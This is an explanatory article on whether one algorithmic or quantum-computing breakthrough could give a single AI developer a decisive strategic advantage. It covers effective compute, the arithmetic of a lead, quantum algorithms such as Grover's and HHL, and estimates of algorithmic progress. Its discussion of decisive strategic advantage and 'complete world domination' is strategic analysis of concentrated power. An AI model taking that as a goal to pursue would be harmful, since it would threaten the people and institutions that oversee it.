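# Could a single algorithmic or quantum breakthrough give one AI developer a decisive lead?

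## What would count as an algorithmic edge and a decisive lead?

An algorithmic edge in artificial intelligence (AI) is a method, known to one developer but not its rivals, that produces better AI from the same computing power or the same AI from less. Some people in the field think that one such edge, or the use of a quantum computer, could put a single developer so far ahead that nobody ever catches up. They worry most about AI that writes code, because AI systems are software and a better programmer can help build a better AI. The claim depends on both a technical question, how much a new method can do, and a political one, what its owner could do with the result.

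### Training, compute and effective compute

Systems such as ChatGPT or the coding agent Claude Code run on neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, code or images, and a training procedure adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey that more than 100 experts prepared for policymakers. In post-training, developers then refine the network on narrower data or reward it for good outputs, such as correct code. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

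Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For language models, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use a common approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a research institute's regularly updated set of figures, estimates that the number of operations used to train frontier language models (the most capable at a given time) has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

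A better algorithm does the work of extra chips. Suppose a developer finds a method that reaches with 10²⁴ operations a level of ability that used to take 10²⁵. The compute efficiency gain is ten, and researchers often write, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains:

effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

With the new method, the developer can train the old model with a tenth of the compute, or use its full 10²⁵ operations to train a model that would have taken 10²⁶ with the old method. A rival without the new method would then need ten times as much compute to match that model.

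An edge can also be roughly converted into time this way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on very rapid AI progress, estimates that effective compute from pre-training grows more than tenfold a year, and that including post-training raises the pace to the equivalent of more than thirtyfold. A tenfold edge equals one year of ordinary progress at the tenfold rate, or about eight months at the thirtyfold rate. Both rates are uncertain, since the estimates of yearly efficiency gains that Epoch AI collected range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

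The multiplication also treats the gain as the same at every model size, but it may vary. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ operations and multiplies it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative to the usual model, C = A × T, where C is capability, A the state of the algorithms and T training compute. In the alternative, better algorithms help only while T is larger than A, so with T fixed, capability stops at T². An algorithmic edge would then be worth most to whoever already has the most chips, and a small laboratory might gain little from a major discovery.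 But the same paper also suggests that developers may have found methods that favour large training runs because they kept enlarging their runs, and that with fixed compute they might find methods that suit small ones.

Epoch AI suspects that better training data accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress, so an edge could just as well be a recipe for producing data as a new piece of mathematics. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, also complicates measurements of progress. The smaller model looks very efficient because the usual tally leaves out the compute used for its teacher, but distillation does not by itself advance the frontier.

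An efficiency gain is an edge only while one developer has it to itself. Mertens and colleagues try to separate private gains from shared ones, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores (y) on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of ability:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log(training compute) + period + developer + model

The period term captures progress shared across the field. The developer term captures "secret sauce", meaning what one company does better than others in all its models. A sudden breakthrough would not fit neatly into either term. If a company used a new trick in only one or two models, much of the effect would be captured by the last term, along with tuning, specialisation and luck. This kind of analysis can therefore show that companies differ in efficiency, but not that any of them holds a single decisive algorithm.

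### Two uses of "quantum advantage"

Quantum advantage means that a quantum computer solves a stated problem faster, or with fewer resources, than any known method on an ordinary, or "classical", computer. Quantum computers store information in qubits, physical systems that can be in combinations of 0 and 1, and some algorithms use this in ways that classical computers cannot copy efficiently, as far as anyone knows. *A framework for quantum advantage* (Lanes, Beji and colleagues, 2025) requires that the output can be rigorously validated and that the quantum hardware improves efficiency, cost or accuracy over classical computation alone. Lanes, Beji and colleagues work at IBM and Pasqal, which both build quantum computers, so they have a stake in how advantage is defined, though their definition is fairly strict. They reject several earlier claims based on drawing random samples from quantum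 circuits, because nobody could certify the samples. In *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more generous to recent experiments of this kind. He now sees their main weakness as the lack of a direct check, rather than a lack of confidence in the advantage.

The words "any known" also matter because no one has proved that a large general gap between quantum and classical computing exists, and a better classical program can overturn a claim. Lanes and colleagues therefore want each claim treated as a hypothesis for others to try to disprove, and IBM's *The dawn of quantum advantage* (2025) predicts a series of contested claims rather than one historic moment.

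An advantage in this sense is always specific to a particular task. IBM (2026) and the software company Algorithmiq announced one in July 2026 for simulating an irregular quantum material. Such a result does not make a language model cheaper to train or better at programming.

People also use the phrase loosely, for a leap in AI coding that leaves competitors far behind. This use has no settled definition, stated problem, threshold or test that could refute the claim, and it usually doesn't involve a quantum computer. "Algorithmic edge" and "capability gap" are clearer terms for the same thing.

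AI can also improve quantum algorithms, which is easy to confuse with a quantum computer improving AI. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* describes an October 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude Mythos 5 had redesigned eight routines for future quantum computers. One needed about 17 times fewer resource-intensive operations than an earlier design optimised for using few qubits, but used 12% more qubits.

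### Calendar lead and capability gap

Suppose developer A reaches some level of ability in January and developer B reaches it in July. In July, A has a calendar lead of six months, because that is how long ago A was at B's current level. The capability gap is the difference between their abilities in July, which depends on how much A has improved since January.

On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, the same lead in time can mean very different leads in capability. The index's frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before answering) appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without that feature. A six-month lead equals 7 points at the faster rate and 3 at the slower one. If research sped up tenfold from today's rate, the same six months would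 equal 70 points. The capability gap can also shrink while the calendar lead stays the same. If A stalls in July and B keeps following A's old path at A's old pace, the gap closes over the next six months, but the calendar lead remains six months until B catches up.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, claims that on several occasions in the last 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it stood 30 years earlier. He argues that if AI makes change 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of about four months to three years would be equivalent to that 30-year lead. The arithmetic holds, but the historical premise is weaker (Kokotajlo admits that he is not a historian), and applying it to AI assumes that weapons, factories and armies speed up along with the research.

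The size of a lead also depends on the measure. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score on the Capabilities Index, but Epoch AI's *AI software progress* records that it led on mathematics and not on software engineering. A claim about a lead in coding AI therefore needs a measure of coding.

### Decisive, dominant or merely ahead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined it as a lead, in technology and other respects, large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination", as quoted in an essay Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis. This is a very high standard, and the EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that it changes over time, since a technology that would have won the world in the year 1000 might not win it today. Domination may also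 require more than the power to destroy, since a state with nuclear missiles can ruin a rival it cannot govern. The holder may have to be safe against every present and future attack.

A company can succeed commercially without gaining a decisive lead. In a winner-take-most competition, the leader gets most of the gains, but rivals survive. A company with 80% of the revenue from AI coding tools would be in this position, yet its customers could still leave and its government could still tax it, regulate it or break it up. An ordinary market lead, meaning a better product or a larger market share, is weaker still because a competitor's next release may reverse it. Neither position requires a large capability gap, since a company can win customers through lower prices or by bundling its product with software they already use.

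Political writing on AI often mixes these meanings. Mateusz treats Bostrom's term as equivalent to both "robust military superiority", a phrase used by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and "decisive economic and military advantage", used by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The terms don't seem equivalent, because a country could be sure of winning a war against its main rival, at heavy cost, and still be far from dominating the world. Mateusz describes such a case later in the essay and calls the advantage non-decisive.

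### Four conditions that must hold together

For one breakthrough to produce a decisive strategic advantage, four things have to be true.

- The edge is large. Rivals must be unable to cancel it by spending more: a tenfold gain in efficiency does little against a competitor with ten times the compute that can use it as well.
- It stays exclusive. Diffusion, the spread of a method or capability from its first holder to others, can happen through publication, departing staff, spies, independent rediscovery or distillation.
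- It lasts long enough to be useful, or it compounds, for instance because the better AI speeds up the research that produces the next one.
- It converts into economic or military power on the scale that Bostrom's definition demands.

The chance that all four conditions hold is lower than the chance that any single one does. If each had an 80% chance, independently of the others, all four would hold about 41% of the time. At 50% each, the figure is about 6%. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates, and the conditions are almost certainly not independent. The correct calculation multiplies the chance that the edge is large by the chance that a *large* edge stays exclusive, then by the chance that a large and exclusive edge lasts or compounds, and so on.

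Dependence between the conditions can change the result a lot. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI research is about to become explosively fast. If it is, each condition has a 90% chance of holding, and if not, each has a 40% chance. Each condition still has a 50% chance on average, but the chance that all four hold is now about 15%, more than double the earlier 6%, because the same unknown fact makes them more likely to hold or fail together. Dependence can also lower the chance that all four hold. A large edge attracts spies and imitators, and using it to make money or weapons usually lets others study the results. If a large edge had only a 25% chance of staying exclusive and the other figures stayed at 50%, the total would fall to about 3%.

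Splitting a claim into steps can mislead, because almost any claim looks improbable when it is split into enough of them. These steps also depend on one another. A modest edge that compounds may become a large one, and a very large edge may need only a few weeks of secrecy.

The main camps disagree about different conditions for a decisive lead. Kokotajlo thinks discoveries that a leader keeps to itself can compound, and gives a chance of at least 30% that one project ends up able to take a decisive advantage. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes laboratories and investors organising around the possibility that AI will improve itself. The analyst Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, expects diffusion to erode any American edge, as it ended the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. Mertens and colleagues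 think compute decides who leads, since it explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier in their data, which end in March 2025. Mateusz doubts that even great superiority would be decisive, because the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and failed to impose its will on either.

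## Could quantum computers give one developer an edge in AI?

A quantum edge in AI would mean that a developer used a quantum computer to train a model, or to help one write code, faster or more cheaply than rivals could with ordinary chips. Nobody has demonstrated this for a language model. Several quantum algorithms might do this in theory. Some offer a quadratic speedup, which turns a task of 10¹² steps into one of about 10⁶, and others offer an exponential speedup, which can turn it into one of a few thousand. But each quantum step is slow, so the saving in time is smaller than the saving in steps. The practical test is the crossover point, the problem size above which the quantum method takes less total time than the best classical one.

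### Qubits and error correction

The state of a qubit has two amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. The state of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n 0s and 1s. Forty qubits have about 10¹² amplitudes, and a single operation can change them all. But measuring the qubits gives only one string, with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude, and destroys the rest of the information. A quantum algorithm therefore has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out before the measurement, and researchers know how to do that for only some problems.

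Qubits also make mistakes. In the leading machines an operation on two qubits fails less than once in 200 tries, and in some cases closer to once in 1,000, according to Eisert and Preskill (2025), in *Mind the gaps*, a review of the obstacles to useful quantum computing. These machines can run fewer than 10⁴ such operations in one calculation, while a broadly useful machine may need 10¹². Error correction is the way across. It spreads one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones and keeps checking them for errors without reading the data they hold. For the surface code, a leading scheme, the error rate is roughly:

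logical error rate ≈ 0.1 × (p / 0.01)^((c + 1)/2)

Here p is the error rate of the physical qubits and c is the "distance" of the code, which uses c² physical qubits for each logical one. If p is 0.001, a distance of 19 brings the logical error rate down to 10⁻¹¹, which is low enough to run 1,000 logical qubits for 10⁸ steps. That would take about a million physical qubits, including the necessary helper qubits, and today's machines have hundreds. Newer codes could cut the overhead by orders of magnitude on hardware that can connect distant qubits.

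Error correction also takes time. In a Google experiment that Eisert and Preskill describe, one round of checks took about a microsecond, and a logical operation generally needs several rounds. Neutral-atom machines are orders of magnitude slower. By comparison, an ordinary processor core performs billions of operations a second.

### Searching for a program with Grover's algorithm

The best-known quadratic speedup is Grover's algorithm, from 1996. To find the one right item in an unsorted list of M, an ordinary computer has to check about half the list on average. Grover's algorithm starts with equal amplitudes for all the items. Each step flips the sign of the right item's amplitude and then reflects every amplitude about the average, which makes the right item's amplitude a little larger. After about 0.79 × √M steps, a measurement almost certainly gives the right item.

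Suppose a developer is searching 10¹² candidate programs for one that passes a set of tests. Grover's algorithm needs about 785,000 steps. In each step, the quantum computer has to run all the candidates on the tests at once and then undo the calculation, because leftover data would spoil the cancellation that the algorithm relies on. Each step also takes as long as the slowest candidate the developer allows.

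Suppose that testing one candidate takes a million operations, that an ordinary processor core performs 10⁹ operations a second, and that a quantum computer performs 10⁵ logical operations a second. One core would need 32 years to try every candidate. The quantum computer would need six months, but 1,000 ordinary cores would finish in 12 days. These assumptions favor the quantum computer, since it can take many quantum gates to reproduce a single instruction on an ordinary processor.

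Buying more quantum computers helps less than buying more ordinary ones. If 100 quantum computers divide the list, each has 10¹⁰ candidates and needs about 78,500 steps, so the search becomes only ten times as fast. In general, dividing the list among p machines makes the search √p times as fast with quantum computers and p times as fast with ordinary ones. A longer list favours Grover's algorithm, but with 10¹⁸ candidates the quantum computer in this example would still take 500 years, compared with about 32,000 years for the 1,000 cores.

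*A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier analyses that reach similar conclusions. Babbush and colleagues found that the overhead of error correction will probably cancel out quadratic speedups when the classical method can run in parallel, and Hoefler and colleagues recommended looking for speedups larger than quadratic. Eisert and Preskill think Grover's algorithm may eventually be valuable, but "probably not until many decades from now".

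Blind search is also a poor description of programming. 10¹² candidates cover every string of 40 bits, or about five characters of text. For a given number of steps, Grover's algorithm doubles the length of the programs a developer can search exhaustively, from five characters to ten. Coding models succeed because they propose likely programs instead of trying every possibility. Grover's algorithm can also speed up guided searches, but whatever method guides the search then has to run inside the quantum computer. For a coding model, that would mean calculating with billions of weights at every step.

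### Solving equations with HHL

Most exponential speedups for AI derive from HHL, a quantum algorithm that Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published in 2009. It solves systems of linear equations, A × x = b, where the matrix A and the list b are known and x is the list of unknowns. Much of machine learning involves calculations like this.

With n unknowns, a classical computer needs at least n steps just to write the answer down. HHL stores b in the amplitudes of about log₂(n) qubits. It then splits this state into components that A merely stretches or shrinks, measures each stretching factor without destroying the state, and divides by it. The amplitudes of the resulting state are proportional to x. The running time grows as:

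log(n) × s² × κ² / ε

Here s is the number of non-zero entries in each row of A, ε is the allowed error, and κ, the condition number, is the ratio between A's largest and smallest stretching factors. For 10¹² unknowns, log₂(n) is only about 40. But if s or κ grows with n, much or all of the speedup disappears. The formula also leaves out the time needed to load A and b into the quantum computer and read x from it.

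### Training a neural network with a quantum solver

Junyu Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024 using a solver of this type for the training itself. Wolf and colleagues describe their scheme in detail and say that, to their knowledge, it is the first theoretical demonstration that quantum computing can exponentially speed up the full training routine.

Ordinary training repeats one small update. The computer works out the gradient, which is how the network's error would change if each weight changed slightly, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

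new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The gradient usually depends on products and powers of the weights, so these updates are not linear equations and HHL cannot solve them. Liu and colleagues first approximate the update with a polynomial. They then use Carleman linearization, which makes the update linear by treating every product of weights as a new unknown. If u and v are weights, for example, then u², u × v and v² become separate unknowns. With N weights and products of up to three weights, the list of unknowns grows from N entries to N + N² + N³, or about 10¹⁸ for a network with a million weights.

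Next, the method combines the equations for all the training steps, say 100 steps, into one system. Its solution contains the whole history of the training run, including the final weights. A classical computer would gain nothing from this, because the system is far larger than the original problem. A quantum solver's running time grows mainly with the logarithm of the system's size, so it can in principle handle the extra unknowns. Finally, repeated measurements identify which weights differ significantly from zero and estimate their values.

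The scheme needs a small learning rate and update equations with only a few non-zero terms each. The system must also be "dissipative", meaning that errors shrink from one step to the next. In the simplest case, this requires the training error to curve upwards in every direction around the current weights, which Wolf and colleagues call "an unnatural requirement for typical NNs".

In November 2026, Wolf and colleagues published an estimate of how long all this would take. They modelled 100 training steps of a ResNet, an image-recognition network, and at first assumed that only 100 of the output weights were significant. They made three comparisons, each including more of the time that a real run would need.

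| Comparison | Parameters at crossover | Time at crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum solver alone against a classical solver for the same equations | about 10³ | about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) |
| The same, with loading and readout | about 10⁶ | about 10¹⁹ seconds (320 billion years) |
| Full quantum training scheme against ordinary training | about 10²¹ | over 10²⁰ seconds (3 trillion years) |

The paper's summary gives slightly rounder limits for the full scheme: more than 10²⁰ parameters and more than 10¹⁹ seconds. That is a billion times as many parameters as a 100-billion-parameter model has, and over 20 times the age of the universe.

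Readout causes most of the delay. Each measurement destroys the quantum state, so the computer has to solve the whole system again before the next measurement. Recovering 100 weights to the chosen accuracy takes about 100³ / 0.01², or 10¹⁰, repetitions. The paper's formulas imply that each repetition takes several centuries, so the job would take that long even if ten billion quantum computers split the repetitions.

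The speedup is also limited in a way that faster quantum hardware would not change. Setting up the equations requires calculating the gradient classically, which takes computation proportional to the number of weights, just as in ordinary training. The quantum scheme calculates the gradient once where ordinary training does so 100 times, so in this example it can be at most about 100 times as fast, even for an infinitely large model. That would be a very large algorithmic edge if anyone could reach it, but not an exponential one. Only networks whose updates follow from some compact rule could avoid this computation, and ordinary dense networks don't have such a rule.

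Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are rough. Some of their simplifications make the estimated running time too low. They assumed that a quantum gate takes 10 nanoseconds, which is very optimistic, and they left out failed runs and the preparation of the special states that the gates consume. Their choice of solver makes the estimate too high, because it is less efficient than the one Liu and colleagues had in mind, for which nobody has published a full hardware estimate. If the constants were similar, the better solver would cut the running time by a factor of roughly 400,000, to several million years. More efficient readout methods might reduce it further.

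Wolf and colleagues also warn that they assumed a single classical processor doing 10⁹ operations a second, and that running the work in parallel could drastically reduce the crossover times. That reduction would have to come from the quantum side, because faster classical chips alone speed up ordinary training and so move the crossover to even larger models. The two methods also produce different results, since ordinary training returns every weight and the quantum scheme returns only a few. When Wolf and colleagues assumed that 10% of the weights were significant, they found no crossover once they included readout.

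The estimate therefore rules out one published scheme for one type of network, by too wide a margin for any plausible correction to reverse. It does not show that every quantum training method would fail.

### Getting data in, getting answers out, and dequantization

Other proposals for quantum machine learning have the same difficulties with input and output. Language models learn from trillions of tokens of ordinary text, and any computer has to read each token at least once to use it. Even an algorithm whose running time grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size can't start until the data is loaded. Many proposals therefore assume quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would let a quantum computer look up many stored items at once, but no one has built it at scale. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, point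 out that the classical processors needed to keep such a memory running could often solve the original problem by themselves.

Reading out a full list of N weights from a quantum computer requires repeating the computation at least about N / ε² times, where ε is the allowed error. For 100 billion weights and an error of 0.01, that is 10¹⁵ repetitions.

Some quantum speedups have also disappeared because classical algorithms improved. In 2018 the computer scientist Ewin Tang studied a quantum algorithm for recommending products that seemed exponentially faster than any classical method. The quantum algorithm assumed that the data was stored in a special structure. Tang gave a classical algorithm comparable access to the data, letting it pick entries at random with larger entries coming up more often, and found that it could do the same task with only a polynomial slowdown. Researchers have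 since "dequantized" a broad class of similar algorithms.

Kerenidis co-invented the algorithm that Tang dequantized and now has a company affiliation. In *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning* (2026), he argues that people draw too strong a conclusion from dequantization. The remaining polynomial speedup is sometimes large. The dequantized algorithms also seem slower in practice than the classical methods people already use, so they may be a poor guide to real competition. This is a fair point, but someone would still need to show on hardware that quantum algorithms beat those everyday methods, and he agrees that this has to wait for large, fast, error-corrected machines with efficient QRAM.

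Quantum neural networks process one example at a time, so they don't have to load a whole dataset at once. An ordinary computer adjusts the settings of a quantum circuit much as it would adjust the weights of a conventional neural network. Their main problem is the "barren plateau", where the gradients in a circuit flexible enough to be interesting usually shrink exponentially as qubits are added, until they are too small to guide training. Circuits with more restrictions are easier to train, but an ordinary computer can often simulate them. *Quantum Deep Learning*, a review by Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes this trade-off as a central unsolved problem. Kerenidis proposes a circuit that he argues avoids it, and says that only experiments can settle whether such circuits are useful on real tasks.

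### The optimists' evidence

In April 2026, Zhao and colleagues published the strongest theoretical result in favour of quantum machine learning, which directly addresses the loading problem. Their method, quantum oracle sketching, takes data samples one at a time, uses each to make a small change to the quantum state, and then discards it. Together, these changes approximate the lookup that QRAM would have provided. The number of samples needed grows with the square of the number of lookups in the algorithm, and the researchers prove that no method can improve on this.

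They then prove an advantage on three tasks: estimating a property of the solution to a system of linear equations, sorting items into two classes, and dimension reduction, which summarises many measurements with a few numbers. For a system with N unknowns, the number of qubits a quantum computer needs grows only as a power of log N, while a classical computer with memory of up to about N^0.99 cannot do the task with the same supply of samples. If the data keep changing while the underlying pattern stays roughly fixed, the number of samples this classical computer needs grows faster than any polynomial. Unlike most claims of quantum advantage, these theorems don't depend on unproven assumptions about what classical computers can compute.

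But the advantage is mainly in memory. The quantum computer still needs roughly N samples and time to process them, and a classical computer with enough memory can also do the static tasks. In simulations with film reviews and measurements of gene activity in single cells, Zhao and colleagues used fewer than 60 logical qubits to match classical methods that needed 10⁴ to 10⁶ times as many stored numbers. At most, that is about 60 million numbers, which fit in a phone's memory.

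Language models are a much harder case because they are deep non-linear networks, while the theorems cover linear methods on sparse, well-behaved data. Reading out the model would again be a problem, because n qubits can yield at most n ordinary bits per readout. At one byte per weight, a model with 100 billion weights would take at least 13 billion readouts from a 60-qubit machine. Extending the result to deep networks would be important because memory is a significant expense in AI, but nobody has done it.

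*Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (Danaci, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports an advantage that doesn't require error correction. In the paper's task, a learner receives quantum states, each with a hidden pattern in its amplitudes, and has to predict the result of a particular measurement. One learner can use the training examples to find the right measurement, while a second has to measure every state in a fixed way and analyse the results on an ordinary computer. In simulations with realistic noise and only 30 to 40 qubits, the second learner would need months or years of measurements to match the first.

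This could be within reach of current hardware, so it is more immediate than anything that needs millions of qubits. But the paper calls the problem "contrived" and extrapolates part of the hardware's performance from simulations of up to 22 qubits. The advantage also depends on the data being quantum states, whereas source code and text are ordinary data that anyone can copy and read without destroying.

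Spiropulu and Neven (2026) make a broader case in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*. Neven leads Google's quantum computing laboratory and Spiropulu co-founded a quantum networking company, so both have an interest in the field's success. They expect advanced AI systems to use quantum computers for problems that ordinary AI can't handle, such as optimisation and factoring large numbers, though factoring matters more for breaking encryption than for building better AI. They count at least 70 known quantum algorithms that scale better than classical methods, and consider many of them useful for AI. They also think it plausible that an AI system with a quantum computer would beat a purely classical one at chess or Go.

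Their most convincing argument is that accurate quantum simulations could supply training data for ordinary AI models. Classical computers need a great deal of computing time to calculate how electrons behave in some molecules and materials. Eisert and Preskill, who are much more cautious about machine learning in general, also expect quantum simulations to supply this kind of data. A developer with exclusive access to it might build better AI for chemistry or materials science. The data seems unlikely to improve a coding model, which learns from existing programs and from tests that run on ordinary computers.

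### What the Aaronson-Ambainis proof rules out

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2008 that huge quantum speedups need some special structure in the problem, such as the repeating pattern that Shor's algorithm exploits to factor numbers. Turturean (2026) proved this in November 2026, in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, for a model that counts how many times an algorithm reads its input. The result makes it clearer where exponential speedups can be found.

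If a quantum algorithm answers a yes-or-no question after reading a string of bits T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in those bits of degree at most 2T. The conjecture was that if such a polynomial varies noticeably from one input to another, at least one bit must have a noticeable influence on it. Turturean proves that if a polynomial of degree d takes values between 0 and 1 and has variance at least ε, some bit has an influence of at least (ε/d)⁷. A classical algorithm can read that bit, find the most influential of the remaining bits, and repeat until the polynomial barely varies. It can therefore estimate the quantum algorithm's answer for most inputs, using a number of reads that is only a fixed power of T.

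The result is probably correct, though it is very new. Swayne's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that Turturean works at the company Physical Superintelligence, whose research system found a complete proof on the third day of a run using a non-public Anthropic model. Lean, a program that checks each logical step of a proof, verified the main theorem and the original conjecture. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* relays a TechCrunch report that Aaronson does not fully understand the proof but considers it correct. According to the Czech news report *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (Root.cz), the paper had not been through normal peer review a few days after the announcement. But other researchers were already working with the result. *Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis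 Conjecture* (2026) explains it, and *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) gives a shorter derivation.

An older theorem, which Microsoft (2020) announced, already limited the quantum speedup for unstructured problems to a fourth power when the algorithm must be right on every input. A task that requires 10¹² classical reads would need at least about 1,000 quantum reads. The new theorem covers algorithms that only have to work on most inputs, which is closer to how people use machine learning.

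Neither theorem rules out quantum speedups for AI, because both count reads rather than total computing time, and text and code are far from random strings. But the theorems do make it unreasonable to expect a large speedup without being able to name the structure behind it. Eisert and Preskill observe that the data in practical machine learning are noisy and show little of the structure that successful quantum algorithms use. Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, of Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI, similarly write in *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (2026) that many real problems "do not appear sufficiently quantum shaped".

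The quantum advantage that IBM and Algorithmiq claimed in July 2026 fits this pattern. The task was to simulate an irregular quantum material, a problem that already has quantum structure. A compact set of physical rules describes the material, so there is no large dataset to load. IBM invites others to try to beat the result with classical computers. Even if the claim survives those attempts, it would be weak evidence that quantum computers could help train AI models on text.

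### Would one developer have the machine to itself?

If a useful quantum method for AI appeared, its owner would need to keep both the method and the hardware from rivals to gain an edge. At present this looks difficult. Academics publish most of the algorithms, and outsiders can rent time on some of the machines. SciTechDaily's *Quantum Computers Just Reached the Holy Grail* (2025) describes how a team from two American universities used two of IBM's 127-qubit processors through the cloud to demonstrate an exponential speedup on a pattern-guessing puzzle. There are also many types of hardware. Ji and colleagues review experiments on superconducting circuits, trapped ions, neutral atoms, photons and other systems, and Eisert and Preskill say that nobody yet knows which type will scale best. Within a few years, neutral atoms went from being widely overlooked to being at the forefront of some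 of the work on error correction.

However, cloud access to current quantum computers does not guarantee access to future ones. The first company with a million good qubits could reserve them for its own use, and rivals would take longer to build such a machine than to copy an idea from a paper. Google is the obvious candidate because it has a frontier AI laboratory and a leading quantum group that already work together. A hardware advantage might therefore stay exclusive for longer than an ordinary algorithmic one, but it is less clear that it would be large enough to matter.

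### AI that improves quantum computers

For now, AI helps quantum computing more than quantum computing helps AI. Tomašev and colleagues describe AlphaQubit, a neural network that identifies errors in a surface code with near-optimal accuracy up to intermediate code sizes. Its successor handles larger codes and processes measurements at a rate of less than a microsecond each, which matters because corrections have to keep pace with the machine. Other researchers use AI to look for better error-correcting codes. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that AI with broad scientific knowledge could also help find problems that suit quantum computers, though they call much of this potential speculative.

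In October 2026, Anthropic reported a redesign of eight quantum routines using Claude Mythos 5. A company with better AI might therefore reach useful quantum computing sooner, in which case the quantum computer would be a result of its lead rather than the cause. The savings from such redesigns would have to be far larger before they helped with training AI. Even if the whole scheme that Wolf and colleagues analysed ran 17 times faster, matching the 17-fold saving on the most resource-intensive operations in one of the redesigned routines, their estimate of 10¹⁹ seconds would fall only to about 19 billion years.

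## How much can a single algorithmic breakthrough gain?

Nobody can yet train a language model on a quantum computer, so an algorithmic edge would have to come from a better method for ordinary chips. Single changes of this kind have cut the compute a developer needs by factors of about 1.2 to perhaps 350. How long a lead such a gain gives depends on how fast rivals improve without it, and the main estimates of that rate range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

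### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers usually fix a level of performance and compare how much compute developers needed to reach it in different years. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, developers could match it with 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the measured gain depends on the target. An old method can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, which makes newer methods look only slightly better. It might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, in which case researchers would attribute nearly all the improvement to the newer methods.

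Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a formula that links a model's error in predicting text to its number of weights, N, and training tokens, D:

error ≈ A / N^α + B / D^β

A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. They assumed that better methods make each weight and each token count for a fixed percentage more every year, and chose the percentages that fitted best. On this estimate, the compute needed for a given error halves about every eight months, or falls roughly threefold a year. But versions of the formula in which α and β change fitted almost as well, so the researchers could not tell from the data whether gains are the same at every scale.

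To include newer models, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores on 38 benchmarks into one capability number, C, and assumed that:

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The researchers estimated k at 0.168, the average across three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because each family used one recipe at several sizes. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. Small errors in k change this estimate a lot. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold reduction, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold one. The full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

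The highest of the main estimates comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score on a combined index of benchmarks falls after a model first reaches that score. For each score, it fits a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute to date. Using models from 2023 to 2025, it finds that the compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. The author's overall guess for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

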